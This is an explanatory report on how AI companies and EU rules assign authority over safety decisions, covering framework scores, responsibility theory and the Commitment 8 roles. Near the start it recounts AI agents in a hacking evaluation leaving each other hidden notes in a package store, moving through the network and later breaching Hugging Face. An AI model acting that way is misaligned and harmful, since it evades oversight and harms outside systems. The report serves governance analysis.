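# Who decides on AI safety risk: how organisations assign decision authority, and what works

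## What it means to have authority over an AI safety decision

Companies that build frontier models, the most capable AI systems, must decide many times during each model's life whether to continue or stop. They face this choice before training, during tests, at release and whenever something looks wrong afterwards, and a bad decision can seriously harm people outside the company. Decision authority is the recognised power to make one of these choices and have others carry it out. A company's policies usually name somebody who holds this authority, but outsiders find it hard to check whether that person decides in practice.

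On Saturday 27 June 2026, a monitoring tool at OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, raised an alert about a port sweep on the network where the company trains and tests its models. A port sweep tries the network entrances of one machine after another to see which are open. Responders traced the sweep to a test of the hacking ability of AI agents, which are models that take actions on a computer by themselves. The agents were leaving each other notes in a store of software packages and using the same store to move through the network. Someone had to decide whether to stop the test. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the on-call staff "advised that stopping the evaluation run was not required". The activity continued, and in July agents in tests of this kind broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

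Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the same staff "determined" that the test did not need to stop. Determining this means making the decision, whereas advising leaves it to someone else. OpenAI's account of that day does not name anyone who received the advice.

### Responsibility, accountability, authority and expertise

In everyday speech, people often don't distinguish between expertise, duty, blame and authority, but the response to a security alert shows how they differ. A responder who can tell a port sweep from ordinary traffic has expertise, but that doesn't give her the right to switch anything off. Responsibility is the duty to look after something, such as the alerts on a given shift or the conduct of a given test, though after an accident the word means blame. Authority is the right to give an order, such as to switch a system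 off.

Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, defined accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a board, court or regulator. The actor has to explain and justify what he did, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Cooper, Laufer and colleagues (2022), in *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society*, take this to mean that any real arrangement has to specify who is accountable, for what, to whom and under which circumstances. They also point out that the accountable person need not have caused the harm. A corporate officer, for example, may have to answer for it because of the post she holds.

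One alert can involve an engineer who understands it, a research team that owns the test, a manager who can halt the test and a chief executive who will have to explain the alert later. Organisations split these duties on purpose; the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, for example, divides duties over risk four ways. The split causes problems when each person assumes that one of the others has the power to stop the test.

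*Who Can Say No?* (2026), an essay on the control of frontier AI, sets a strict test for the power to say no. Recommending a stop, requesting a delay and publishing concerns do not count. The essay's example is a rocket launch, where every station answers in turn and one "no-go" holds the rocket without anyone having to win an argument. This is a veto, the power to stop what others want to do. The essay also demands the name of whoever said yes to a system that later caused harm. A veto does not supply that name, because ten people can each decline to object and the launch will go ahead without any of them having chosen it.

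### The decisions at stake

"Whether to release the model" is the decision that gets the attention. There are at least seven:

- Whether to train a model, or to carry on training it. Agents act on real computers while they learn, so harm can begin here.
- Whether to test it, and behind what barriers. OpenAI ran its hacking tests with some safeguards switched off, in order to see the model's full ability.
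- Whether staff may use it inside the company. The model behind most of the July intrusion was a prototype that OpenAI did not intend to release, and a rule that applies only at release would have missed it.
- Whether to release it, and to whom.
- Whether to pause or end something already under way.
- Whether to restart it, and on what evidence that the fault is gone.
- Whether to accept a risk, which means recording a decision to go ahead although some of the risk remains.

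The last of these runs through all the others. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, divide risk management into planning, identification, analysis, evaluation and mitigation. An organisation sets its criteria for acceptable risk in the planning stage and judges a particular risk against them at evaluation, perhaps a year later and with different people in the room. Authority over the limit and authority over the judgement can therefore sit in different places. (Ziosi and colleagues left recording, reporting, monitoring and review out of their survey to keep it manageable. Those are the activities that would later show who decided.)

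Pausing differs from the other decisions because a test continues unless somebody acts to stop it, so a run can go on for days without anyone explicitly deciding to continue it. After the July incident, OpenAI promised to "clarify decision rights" over pausing or ending affected activity, isolating systems and approving their restoration, which suggests that those rights were not fully clear in June.

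### The problem of many hands

When an AI safety decision turns out badly, it is often hard to say who was to blame because many people contributed to it. The political theorist Dennis Thompson described the same difficulty in government in his 1980 paper *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, and called it the problem of many hands. So many officials contribute in so many ways to what a modern state does that it is hard to attribute the result to any of them. Thompson rejected the two usual solutions, which are to make the person at the top answer for everything or to hold the organisation answerable as a whole. He argued that both distort what responsibility means.

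Helen Nissenbaum, a philosopher of technology, applied the idea to computing in 1996. She found many hands at four levels: no one person in an institution is responsible for every development decision, separate groups write separate parts of the software, the finished program depends on other programs, and all of it runs on hardware that has its own faults. Cooper and colleagues, including Nissenbaum, updated the list for machine learning. One group frames the task and picks the data, another chooses and trains the model, and another monitors it in use. Many projects also start from a model that another company trained, which is itself the work of many hands. Nissenbaum also warned against blaming the computer, because people who have found one explanation for an injury tend to stop looking for the human part in it. "The model broke out" can end the search in this way, because it explains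 the injury without mentioning any person.

The Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation machine, massively overdosed six patients in the 1980s and contributed to the deaths of three. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012) lists software errors, inadequate testing, a bad interface and weak follow-up of accident reports among the causes. Nancy Leveson and Clark Turner, who analysed the accidents, concluded that it was hard to blame a single person. One operator testified that she had grown used to the machine's cryptic error messages, most of which had nothing to do with patient safety. She tended to ignore them, and did not notice when the machine was about to give an overdose.

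Philosophers disagree about how hard it is to say who is responsible. Thompson had written that it is difficult "even in principle". Braham and van Hees (2009), in *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility*, replied that such conclusions are too quick and come mainly from the method of analysis. Thompson's later work moves some way towards their view. Thompson (2017), in *Designing Responsibility*, judges individuals by whether their acts or omissions were a cause of the outcome and whether they acted without ignorance or compulsion. He finds most of the standard excuses weak. "If I hadn't done it, someone else would have" cannot be valid, because everyone in the chain could say the same and nobody would be responsible. Ignorance fails as an excuse when it is deliberate or negligent. An executive who did not foresee a particular slip can still be responsible if she should have known that slips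 of that kind were likely, for instance because staff had strong reasons to finish fast. People who say "I had no choice" generally did have choices, but unpleasant ones.

The individual faults behind an oil spill or a banking crisis, even added together, look small beside the damage. Thompson proposes moving part of the responsibility from the outcome to the design of the organisation. Specific people would monitor how decisions are made and correct defects in the process or recommend corrections. If they neglected this job, it would be clear whom to blame for the next failure. They need to be independent and to know the organisation well. These requirements are hard to combine because inside knowledge tends to come from years of friendship with the people under scrutiny.

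His example of bad design is the Deepwater Horizon, a drilling rig in the Gulf of Mexico where an explosion killed eleven workers in 2010. When the rig exploded, the workers did not know who was in charge. Many people had the knowledge and authority to change the practices that led to the disaster. Many of the choices that raised the risk had saved the companies time and money.

In an AI company, responsibility for a decision can disappear in practice if nobody records who made it. This matters more to companies than whether responsibility can disappear in principle. Cooper and colleagues regard tracing harm through borrowed components as a technical difficulty that engineers can address. The goal is traceable responsibility, which means that an outsider can later establish who made a decision, what information they had and what power they held.

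### Formal and real authority

Naming a decision-maker in advance solves less than it seems to, because that person may depend on somebody else for the answer. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, built an economic model of the gap between what they call formal authority, which is the right to decide, and real authority, which is effective control over the decision.

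A superior and a subordinate face several possible projects that look identical until someone investigates. Some would be very bad, so neither would choose without knowing which. The superior holds formal authority. By investigating, she has probability E of learning what every project would bring, and he has probability e. If she learns this, she picks her own favourite whatever he recommends. If only he learns it, he recommends his favourite and she approves it, because it has a fair chance of suiting her and a guess of her own could be far worse. If neither learns it, no project goes ahead. The subordinate therefore decides, in effect, with probability (1 − E)e.

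Suppose a busy executive has E = 0.2 and a diligent engineer has e = 0.8. The engineer in effect decides with probability (1 − 0.2) × 0.8 = 0.64. If the executive looks into things more and raises E to 0.6, that probability falls to (1 − 0.6) × 0.8 = 0.32. The executive has the same formal right to decide in both cases.

That second figure assumes his effort is fixed, but in the model his effort changes. He investigates up to the point where the marginal cost of his effort equals (1 − E)b, where b is what he gains when his preferred option goes ahead. The more often she overrules him, the less he gains from investigating. For example, if his marginal cost is b times e, then e equals 1 − E, and raising E from 0.2 to 0.6 cuts e from 0.8 to 0.4.

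| | Superior decides | Subordinate in effect decides | Neither knows |
|---|---|---|---|
| E = 0.2, e = 0.8 | 0.20 | 0.64 | 0.16 |
| E = 0.6, e still 0.8 | 0.60 | 0.32 | 0.08 |
| E = 0.6, e falls to 0.4 | 0.60 | 0.16 | 0.24 |

With these costs, closer supervision gives the superior more control but reduces the probability that anyone understands the choice, from 0.84 to 0.76. The exact numbers depend on the cost curves, but the subordinate's effort always falls as E rises.

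Aghion and Tirole then add features common in large companies. A superior with too many matters to decide learns less about each and approves more of them. Urgency has the same effect, because she checks a project less thoroughly when its useful life is shorter. A subordinate whose aims differ enough from hers does better to withhold early information, because it would help her overrule him. They also describe an arrangement in which the subordinate may start without approval and the superior can stop the work later at a cost, so she steps in only if she discovers that the loss is large. This arrangement most closely matches a test that is already running when the alert comes in.

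The model's biggest mismatch with AI safety decisions is in the last column of the table. When neither party knows enough, no project goes ahead in the model and no harm results, whereas a test already under way continues. The model also leaves out outsiders. The superior considers only her own profit and the subordinate only his own benefit, so neither considers the effects on a company like Hugging Face. A subordinate in the model stays silent to keep control, never because he fears losing his job. The model covers deadlines only in its extension on urgency.

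Commercial pressure is even harder to fit in, because it can influence a superior who already has all the information she needs. *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (Marcus, 2026) relays a New York Times report that two employees had emailed executives about poor monitoring of models during tests. The executives reportedly replied that testing had to move fast to release the models on time. If that account is right, the warning reached people with formal authority, and a higher E alone would not have helped.

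### Six questions for any case

Aghion and Tirole concede that real authority is hard to measure. They suggest, among other measures, counting how often superiors overrule subordinates, and correcting for proposals that subordinates never make because they expect to be overruled. Outsiders rarely get this data from an AI company, but they can trace a single decision backwards with six questions.

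1. Whom did the organisation name to decide? A job title in a policy is an answer, and "the company" is not. Sometimes the honest answer is nobody.
2. What did that person know at the time? The useful comparison is with what people further down knew. Thompson observes that those who see a defect may lack the power to fix it while those with the power have not heard of it.
3. Could that person stop the activity? This includes having the technical means, at the hour in question, without asking anyone first. A right to recommend a stop means no.
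4. Who could overrule them? Overruling works in both directions, and someone who can restart a halted test has as much control over it as the person who halted it. Escalation, the passing of a concern to someone with more authority, belongs here as well.
5. What record did they leave? The commission on the attacks of 11 September 2001 chose not to assign individual blame and wrote sentences such as "Information was not shared". Thompson objects that nobody can redesign an office on the strength of that, because it gives no clue as to which office failed.
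6. What followed for them? This is the part of Bovens's definition that organisations most easily leave out. It covers people who stopped something needlessly as well as people who let something run, since the treatment of the first group affects what on-call staff will advise the next time an alert comes in.

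## What companies' published safety frameworks say about who decides

An outsider who wants to know whom an AI company has named to decide on safety risks, if anyone, can usually start with its frontier safety framework. In this policy, a developer publishes how it assesses and limits severe risks from its most capable models. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, proposed such policies in 2023, and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published the first that September. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to write one, and four more later joined them. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve companies that had published one by December 2025.

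Most of the frameworks use thresholds. The company describes an ability that would make a model dangerous, such as giving a novice real help in making a known biological weapon, and tests new models for it. If a model has the ability or comes close, the company adds safeguards and then judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

That procedure involves several decisions, from choosing the threshold to accepting the remaining risk, and a company can be precise about one and vague about the rest. The *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) of Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, divides the work into five steps: identifying risks, assessing the model without safeguards, adding safeguards, assessing the remaining risk, and deciding whether to accept it. The framework mostly uses "we" for whoever carries out the first four steps. In the fifth, "the appropriate governance function" must find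 the remaining risk acceptable before a release.

METR found conditions for halting a release in nine of the twelve policies, conditions for halting development in eight, and accountability measures in all twelve. The last figure does not show that every company has oversight in place, because METR also counted intentions to set it up.

### How the frameworks scored

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) graded the same twelve companies on how much they had committed to. They did the work at SaferAI, which rates AI companies' risk management, and used 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation, nuclear power and banking. The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups: risk identification, risk analysis and evaluation, risk treatment, and risk governance. Within each group, the team gave more weight to the criteria it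 judged more important.

A company scores 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100% on each criterion. A score of 0 means the company does not mention the matter, and 50% means it has a structured approach with important gaps. The wording "we may" scores lower than "we will".

One researcher did the initial scoring for governance and another did it for the other three groups. Two more then reviewed all 780 scores, and the team published its reasoning for each. The scores are still the judgements of a few people in one organisation. The team also discloses that SaferAI had helped write the framework of G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, which came third overall.

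Overall scores range from 8% for Cohere, a Canadian developer, to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. On governance, the median is 20% and Anthropic leads with 49%. A company that copied the best of the twelve companies' provisions for each governance criterion would score 75%. That is 55 points above the median, the widest such gap in the four groups. Stelling and colleagues suggest this is because AI companies could adopt the risk committees, risk officers and internal audit that older industries worked out long ago, whereas good ways of measuring the risk from a frontier model may not exist yet.

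Decision-making makes up a quarter of the governance score, and consists of four equally weighted criteria. Anthropic got 50% for risk owners, the people answerable for managing particular risks, because it has a Responsible Scaling Officer but does not specify whether that officer owns all AI risks. It got 0% for a management risk committee and 75% for its go/no-go procedure, the rules for deciding whether a model may proceed. For escalation in an incident it got 50%, having promised procedures for cases such as pausing training. The average is (50 + 0 + 75 + 50) / 4 = 43.75, which rounds to 44%. Here are the same items for nine of the companies:

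| | Risk owners | Management risk committee | Go/no-go procedure | Escalation in incidents | Decision-making |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| G42 | 0% | 90% | 75% | 50% | 54% |
| Anthropic | 50% | 0% | 75% | 50% | 44% |
| NVIDIA | 50% | 0% | 50% | 75% | 44% |
| Microsoft | 75% | 0% | 75% | 0% | 38% |
| Amazon | 25% | 10% | 75% | 25% | 34% |
| Meta | 10% | 25% | 75% | 10% | 30% |
| OpenAI | 10% | 0% | 75% | 25% | 28% |
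| xAI | 25% | 0% | 10% | 50% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 0% | 0% | 50% | 0% | 13% |

The averages hide differences in the individual scores. Anthropic and the chip maker NVIDIA both average 44%, but NVIDIA scores lower on its go/no-go procedure and higher on emergencies, because it promises regular safety drills. Microsoft has the best score for risk owners and zero for incidents. A reader who wants to know who could stop a hacking test on a Saturday will learn more from the escalation column than from the average.

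Who decides also carries little weight in the overall score. Risk ownership counts for 1/64 of it, a quarter of a quarter of a quarter. A company that went from naming no risk owners to earning full marks by naming one for every risk would gain about 1.6 percentage points.

The median score for having a dedicated executive risk officer is 0%. Eight companies score 0%, Microsoft, G42 and Cohere score 25%, and Anthropic scores 75%. To meet the criterion, a company needs an executive who makes sure that risk management runs properly but does not own the risks. The eight companies may still have someone who makes risk decisions, but they lack this independent check on the decision-maker. Even Anthropic's officer only partly fits the criterion, because that officer approves training and release decisions.

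The study is less clear about who makes the final decision. Six companies score 75% for their go/no-go procedures, partly for showing who decides, but Stelling and colleagues write in their summary that it is unclear who has final decision or veto rights. Both findings can be true if companies usually name a group rather than a person. OpenAI, for example, assigns all final decisions to "Leadership", so outsiders can tell that its safety advisers do not decide, but not which executive does.

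There are also few people who could contest the leadership's decision. Seven of the twelve companies score 10% or less for designating people to challenge management on risk. Only OpenAI and Naver, a South Korean internet company, score above 25% for having a board committee that oversees risk decisions.

### Who decides at five companies

The table below separates those who advise from those who decide. The last column is for anybody else with a veto.

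| Company and version | Who advises | Who decides | Who else has a veto |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind, version 3.1, April 2026 | Inside and outside experts "as needed"; legal, compliance and safety reviewers | "The appropriate governance function", unnamed | Nobody identified |
| Microsoft, version current in December 2025 | No advisory committee; a Chief Responsible AI Officer whose duties are unclear | Designated senior executives | Nobody identified |
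| Meta, 2025 version, since replaced | Leaders from several disciplines; outside experts "where relevant" | A leadership team | Nobody identified |
| Amazon, version current in December 2025 | The team that runs the evaluations | Senior leadership, with no single post singled out | Nobody identified |
| xAI, August 2025 version, since replaced | No standing body | No clear procedure | Nobody identified |

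All rows except the first follow Stelling and colleagues' reading. The rows for Meta and xAI show only what those companies had committed to in 2025. The last column is based on low scores. None of the five got more than 25% for people who can challenge management, or more than 10% for a board risk committee.

Amazon is the most specific about who is told when a model exceeds one of its thresholds. The evaluation team reports it to the senior vice-president for the model development team, the Chief Security Officer and legal counsel. Receiving a report is not the same as having to act on it, though, and one of the three runs the team that built the model.

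Microsoft gives designated senior executives authority over risk, which earned it the top score for risk ownership. It also scored highest for internal audit, at 50%, although it was unclear whether the auditors would examine AI risks or only check whether staff had followed procedure.

xAI (2025), which develops the Grok models, opens its August 2025 framework by introducing procedures that it "may utilize" to manage safety. Stelling and colleagues compared this version with the February 2025 draft and found that "may" had replaced "would" throughout. xAI promised in the draft to notify law enforcement immediately in some cases, but said in the August version only that it might. However, xAI scored 75% for protecting staff who report breaches of the policy.

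Google DeepMind's framework has become less specific about who decides. In version 2.0, from February 2025, the company named three bodies that might review a decision: its AGI Safety Council, its Responsibility and Safety Council, and Google's Trust and Compliance Council. Seven months later, in version 3.0, it replaced these names with "appropriate governance function", and Stelling and colleagues found no clear justification for the change. Version 3.1 adds a one-paragraph section on governance, in which Google writes that responsibilities are "clearly defined and allocated across all levels of the organization" without setting out any of them. A member of GovAI, an AI policy research organisation, reviewed this version in Frontier Risk's *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* and could not find out who is responsible for which decisions, who can block a deployment or what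 happens when internal teams disagree.

The unnamed function also has a limited set of decisions to make. Google requires a judgement that safeguards have reduced the risk to an acceptable level, but if the danger is misuse, it requires this only before an external release. For models that could speed up AI research or undermine human control, it also requires the judgement before high-risk internal use. Further development doesn't have to wait for the judgement in either case. Before a low-risk release, such as one to a few trusted testers, the governance function may also let the company skip the usual assessment of dangerous abilities.

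Google's *AI Responsibility Update 2026* (2026) describes a Launch Review forum at Google DeepMind that approves model releases. This may well be the "appropriate governance function", but Google does not say so in the framework.

At least five of the twelve companies have changed their documents since the SaferAI team scored them. xAI wrote a framework dated 31 December to comply with a new California law (xAI, 2025), and its framework dated 30 June also uses terms from the European code of practice (xAI, 2026). On 8 April 2026 Meta announced its Advanced AI Scaling Framework, which it called more rigorous than the old one (Meta, *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI*, 2026). Google DeepMind released version 3.1 of its framework nine days later. Anthropic issued a new version of its policy in February. OpenAI kept the Preparedness Framework that the SaferAI team had scored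 and added a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which has a section on allocating responsibility for risk management.

The old scores are of little use for judging these new texts. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), published in July, ranked Meta fourth, up from sixth, and xAI seventh, down from fourth. The index covers technical research, transparency and other matters besides governance, so the new ranks do not show whether either company has become clearer about who decides.

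### The test of GPT-4 in India

Even when a company has named a body to approve releases, its staff or partners may go ahead without asking it. OpenAI and Microsoft's joint Deployment Safety Board was supposed to review new models for major risks before public release. In June 2024 the New York Times published an account of how the board had worked from Daniel Kokotajlo, who had joined OpenAI as a governance researcher in 2022 and resigned in April 2024. The NZ Herald reprinted the article.

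Kokotajlo said that in 2022 Microsoft quietly began testing a new version of its Bing search engine in India. Some OpenAI employees believed it contained GPT-4, which OpenAI had not yet released. Kokotajlo said he was told that Microsoft had not obtained the board's approval. The board found out through reports that Bing was behaving strangely towards users. According to Kokotajlo, the board then did nothing to stop Microsoft from releasing it more widely.

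Frank Shaw, a Microsoft spokesperson, disputed this, telling the newspaper that the Indian tests had not used GPT-4 or any other OpenAI model. He said Microsoft first released technology based on GPT-4 in early 2023, after a predecessor of the safety board had reviewed and approved it. His denial was consistent with Semafor's *Early testers reported problems with Microsoft's rogue chatbot Sydney* from February 2023, in which Microsoft said it had been testing a chat feature "based on earlier models" in India since late 2020. OpenAI's spokesperson, Lindsey Held, said the company was proud of its safety record. She did not mention India in the statement quoted.

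Microsoft later confirmed that it had tested GPT-4 in India, according to Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*. The article mainly covers an April 2026 New Yorker investigation by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, based on internal documents and more than 100 interviews. They reported that the test bypassed the joint board and that Microsoft ran it against OpenAI's advice. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI #16*, also treats the lack of approval as confirmed.

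So the central claim no longer depends on Kokotajlo, who had it second-hand. The board's authority is harder to establish. If Shaw was right that a predecessor approved the release in early 2023, a different body may have held the right of approval when the Indian test began. It is also unclear why the board reportedly took no action afterwards. Its members may have lacked the power or the will to stop Microsoft, or they may have looked at the evidence and decided that the product was safe enough.

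Microsoft controlled Bing and could start a test without anyone else's help, whatever rights the board had on paper. OpenAI's objection was only advisory, much like its own on-call staff's advice in June 2026, which was to let a test continue. A body that learns of a test from complaints about it can no longer decide whether the test should start.

OpenAI's directors seem to have had trouble finding out what the joint safety committee had approved. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, an article on a book by the Wall Street Journal reporter Keach Hagey, describes a separate episode from the winter of 2022, when Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told the directors that the committee had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4. Helen Toner, one of the directors, later learned that it had approved only one. If the directors had received the committee's decisions directly,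 they would not have had to rely on Altman's word.

### How much discretion companies need

Companies have good reasons to keep some discretion, because they are writing rules for models that do not exist yet and methods of assessment are still immature. Google DeepMind says it cannot always anticipate which safeguards a future model will need, so it may choose them only when the model reaches a threshold. Microsoft defends its qualitative thresholds on similar grounds, in a passage that METR quotes. A company that commits to one exact test may later find that the test measures the wrong thing, and must then either halt a harmless model or publicly break its own rule.

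A second argument comes from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, which has warned that fixed thresholds could put a careful company at a disadvantage if its rivals go ahead with weaker safeguards. Google accordingly lets its reviewers consider whether other public models are just as capable and less protected. Stelling and colleagues see a danger in such standards, because when one company lowers its protections, the baseline for the others falls too.

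They accept that flexible wording suits a document meant to help a company learn how to manage risk. It is much less suitable for one that outsiders are meant to enforce, which is how lawmakers have begun to treat frameworks.

Technical uncertainty is a much better reason for being vague about safeguards than about who decides. A company may be unable to predict which protections a model will need in two years and still know who will judge whether they are enough. G42 lists the four members of its Frontier AI Governance Board by post, as the Chief Responsible AI Officer, the Head of Responsible AI, the Head of Technology Risk and the General Counsel. Google DeepMind named its councils until September 2025, and the science of risk assessment had hardly become more uncertain by then. G42's example calls for some caution. SaferAI helped with the drafting, and Stelling and colleagues note that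 companies outside the leading five may find ambitious promises easier to publish because they face less pressure to carry them out.

A score based only on published text can also overstate or understate what a company does in practice. Google DeepMind gets 0% for a management risk committee, although Google has a forum that approves its releases. xAI got credit for commitments that it did not always keep. It had promised to share evaluation results, but released Grok 4 without a model card, the document in which developers usually publish them. The scorers also checked whether a company described a process, but could not judge whether the process was any good. A company that promises an outside audit gets credit even if it then picks an auditor who lacks the expertise.

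Companies' rankings also depend on what the scorer assesses. Meta scored 21% and Google DeepMind 20% on the wording of their frameworks. AI Lab Watch, a site whose ratings cover companies' wider safety practices, gave Meta 5% and Google DeepMind 20%.

Independent auditors with access to internal records could show which companies do more than they commit to in writing and which do less. In the versions scored, G42 promised an annual external audit, and Anthropic promised an outside review about once a year. Anthropic limited its review to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes", so the reviewers would check whether the right people had approved a model, but not whether approving it was the right decision.

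## What the European code of practice and US state laws require

Companies wrote their first frontier safety frameworks voluntarily, and nobody outside could make them explain who decides. The European Union, California and New York have since adopted rules that touch on this. The European rules, which go furthest, are in a code of practice that accompanies the AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence. Independent experts prepared the code, which appeared on 10 July 2025, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. Its chapter on safety and security is relevant only to the few companies whose models are advanced enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk, roughly the risk of serious, large-scale harm.

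### The four responsibilities in Commitment 8

Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, set out the safety chapter as ten commitments. Commitment 8 covers responsibility inside the company. A company that signs the chapter promises to define who manages systemic risk at every level of the organisation, and Measure 8.1 divides the work into four responsibilities:

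| Responsibility | What it involves | Who holds it in the code's standard arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight | Watching over the company's whole process for assessing and reducing risk | A committee of the board, such as a risk or audit committee, or another independent body |
| Ownership | Managing the risks themselves and the response to serious incidents | Executives who run the activities that create the risk, such as the Head of Research or Head of Product, and managers under them |
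| Support and monitoring | Helping the owners, checking on them and carrying out risk assessments | At least one executive, such as a Chief Risk Officer |
| Assurance | Telling the board whether the process is adequate | A head of internal audit or similar, with an audit team and, where appropriate, outside auditors |

The people whose work creates a risk own it, and they can also change a training run or delay a product. The executive who monitors risk must not run research, product development or any other core activity that may produce it, because she would then be assessing her own work.

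A company does not have to copy this arrangement, because Measure 8.1 lets it allocate the four responsibilities to suit its structure. A company that does follow the standard arrangement is presumed to have met the measure. The separation rule appears only in the description of that arrangement. So a company that gives research and risk monitoring to the same executive loses the presumption and has to defend its own arrangement, but it has not automatically broken the code. Smaller companies have lighter requirements and may, for example, give oversight to a single director instead of a committee.

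None of the four responsibilities includes the final decision on a release. Under Measure 4.2, a company may go on developing, selling or using a model only if it has determined that the systemic risks are acceptable. The company chooses who decides this. The code gives the Chief Risk Officer no veto and has no rule for cases where she finds a risk unacceptable and the Head of Product disagrees.

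*Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (October 2026), a legal analysis by the European Commission, concentrates on Measure 8.1 because "the need for clarification is greatest here", and gives companies a detailed checklist.

Measure 8.2 requires the company's management bodies to oversee the resources that the people in the table get, including staff, money, access to information and computing power. Computing power matters more here than in most industries, because a risk officer without it cannot test a large model herself and has to trust the research team's results.

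Under Measure 8.3, companies must promote a healthy risk culture, in which the people responsible take "a reasoned and balanced approach". The measure lists possible signs of such a culture. For example, staff can challenge decisions about risk, they say in anonymous surveys that they are comfortable raising concerns, and the company reminds them of its whistleblower policy every year. Another sign is that the company does not retaliate against anyone who gives the authorities information about systemic risk that they reasonably believe to be true. Retaliation includes dismissal, demotion, legal action, bad evaluations and a hostile workplace. Because the signs are only examples, a whistleblower would do better to rely on the EU's 2019 directive on whistleblower protection, which the code does not affect.

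### The three lines model

Commitment 8 closely follows a way of dividing up risk management that banks and other large companies have used for decades. The Institute of Internal Auditors, a professional body, published the best-known version in 2013 as *The Three Lines of Defense in Effective Risk Management and Control*. Business managers own the risks of what they do. Specialists in risk, compliance and security support and challenge them. Internal auditors check both groups' work and report to the board. In the code, these three roles correspond to ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance, with the board's oversight above them.

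The institute revised the model in 2020. It dropped "defense" from the name and allowed managers and risk specialists to share roles, but kept the auditors independent of management. The European code is stricter about risk specialists, at least at the top of the organisation, where its standard arrangement separates their role from that of managers.

In *Three Lines of Defense Against Risks from AI* (2023), Jonas Schuett of GovAI described how AI companies could use the model. Research and product teams would own the risks of the systems they build. Risk, legal, security and similar teams would supply expertise that the builders lack and question their practices. Internal audit would tell the board about shortcomings in either group's work. Schuett expected this to help companies find risks that nobody was covering, improve their existing practices, and make directors less dependent on management's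 own account.

He developed the argument for auditors in a second article, *Frontier AI Developers Need an Internal Audit Function*. He suggested that auditors could be a contact point for whistleblowers, but warned that senior management could compromise the auditors' independence.

*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) also proposed risk owners, board oversight and independent audit, but tied them to measurements. A company would first decide how much risk it will tolerate, then translate that into pairs of indicators, one for how dangerous a model is and one for how well the safeguards work. For instance, if a model's score on a test of hacking ability passes a set level, the safeguards must reach a set level as well. A risk owner would then be accountable for meeting those levels, whereas an owner under Commitment 8 could be managing a risk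 without anyone having agreed what good management means.

Campos worked at SaferAI, whose researchers later graded twelve companies' frameworks under the same four headings as this proposal. The low governance scores therefore measure how far companies are from this kind of structure, but they aren't evidence that it works.

### The four responsibilities in a company of 500 people

Take an invented AI company with 500 staff and yearly revenue of €400 million. By headcount it could pass for a "small mid-cap", a category the EU limits to companies with fewer than 750 staff, but its revenue and assets are too large, so the lighter rules do not apply. It could assign the responsibilities like this:

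- **Oversight:** a risk committee of three directors who have no management job in the company.
- **Ownership:** the Head of Research for training and testing, and the Head of Product for everything after release. The Head of Research makes one manager responsible for hacking tests, and that manager can stop a test at any hour without asking.
- **Support and monitoring:** a Chief Risk Officer with 15 staff and her own computing budget. She carries out risk assessments and gives a written opinion before every release.
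- **Assurance:** a Head of Internal Audit with three staff, who reports to the risk committee and hires an outside auditor once a year.

Suppose the Head of Product goes on leave two months before a launch, and the chief executive asks the Chief Risk Officer to fill in. This breaches the separation rule, because she would then be responsible both for getting the product out on time and for judging whether it is safe to release. Her deputy could take over the assessments, but that would help only if the deputy stopped reporting to her on this launch and joined the executive team, since the standard arrangement requires an executive.

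An arrangement can satisfy the separation rule and still leave her dependent on the chief executive, who wants the launch more than anyone, may set her bonus and can perhaps dismiss her. The rule covers what she runs but not who controls her pay. Measure 8.3 mentions incentives and independence, but again as examples of a healthy culture.

The company would also have to write its own rule for disagreements, because the code does not include one. It could require signatures from both the Head of Product and the Chief Risk Officer, and allow only the chief executive to overrule either, in writing and with notice to the risk committee. An outsider with access to the file could then tell who accepted the risk.

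### Where the three lines fail

Duplicated work is the least serious of the model's known weaknesses. In the invented company, the research team and the risk officer's staff might both test whether an AI model can help someone make a biological weapon. The code makes this likely, because owners manage the assessment process and the monitoring executive also conducts assessments. Some duplication is worthwhile, because a second test can catch a mistake in the first. But it adds little if both teams use the same questions and software, and it can do harm if each team is less careful because it knows the other is testing too.

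Gaps in responsibility are more dangerous because nobody notices them. For example, the Head of Research may be responsible for a model until testing ends, and the Head of Product from the day of release. If engineers use the model inside the company for a month in between, with access to the company's own systems, each executive may assume the other is responsible. Commitment 8 applies to that month in principle, because the code covers a model's whole life, including internal use. But a company can assign all four roles and still have activities that nobody is responsible for. To find them, somebody has to check who is responsible for each activity.

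The third weakness is that the checkers depend on the people they check. Isabella Arndorfer and Andrea Minto found in *The "Four Lines of Defence Model" for Financial Institutions* (2015) that banks' risk staff were often too close to the people making the profits and often lacked the skill to challenge them. Schuett relays a related objection that risk staff may see only what the business chooses to show them. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, a risk officer in this position has formal authority to monitor, but the research team has real authority over what she finds. Giving her a separate computing budget and direct access to test logs would help. So would a rule that only the board can dismiss her or cut her pay, which internal auditing standards already recommend for the head of audit.

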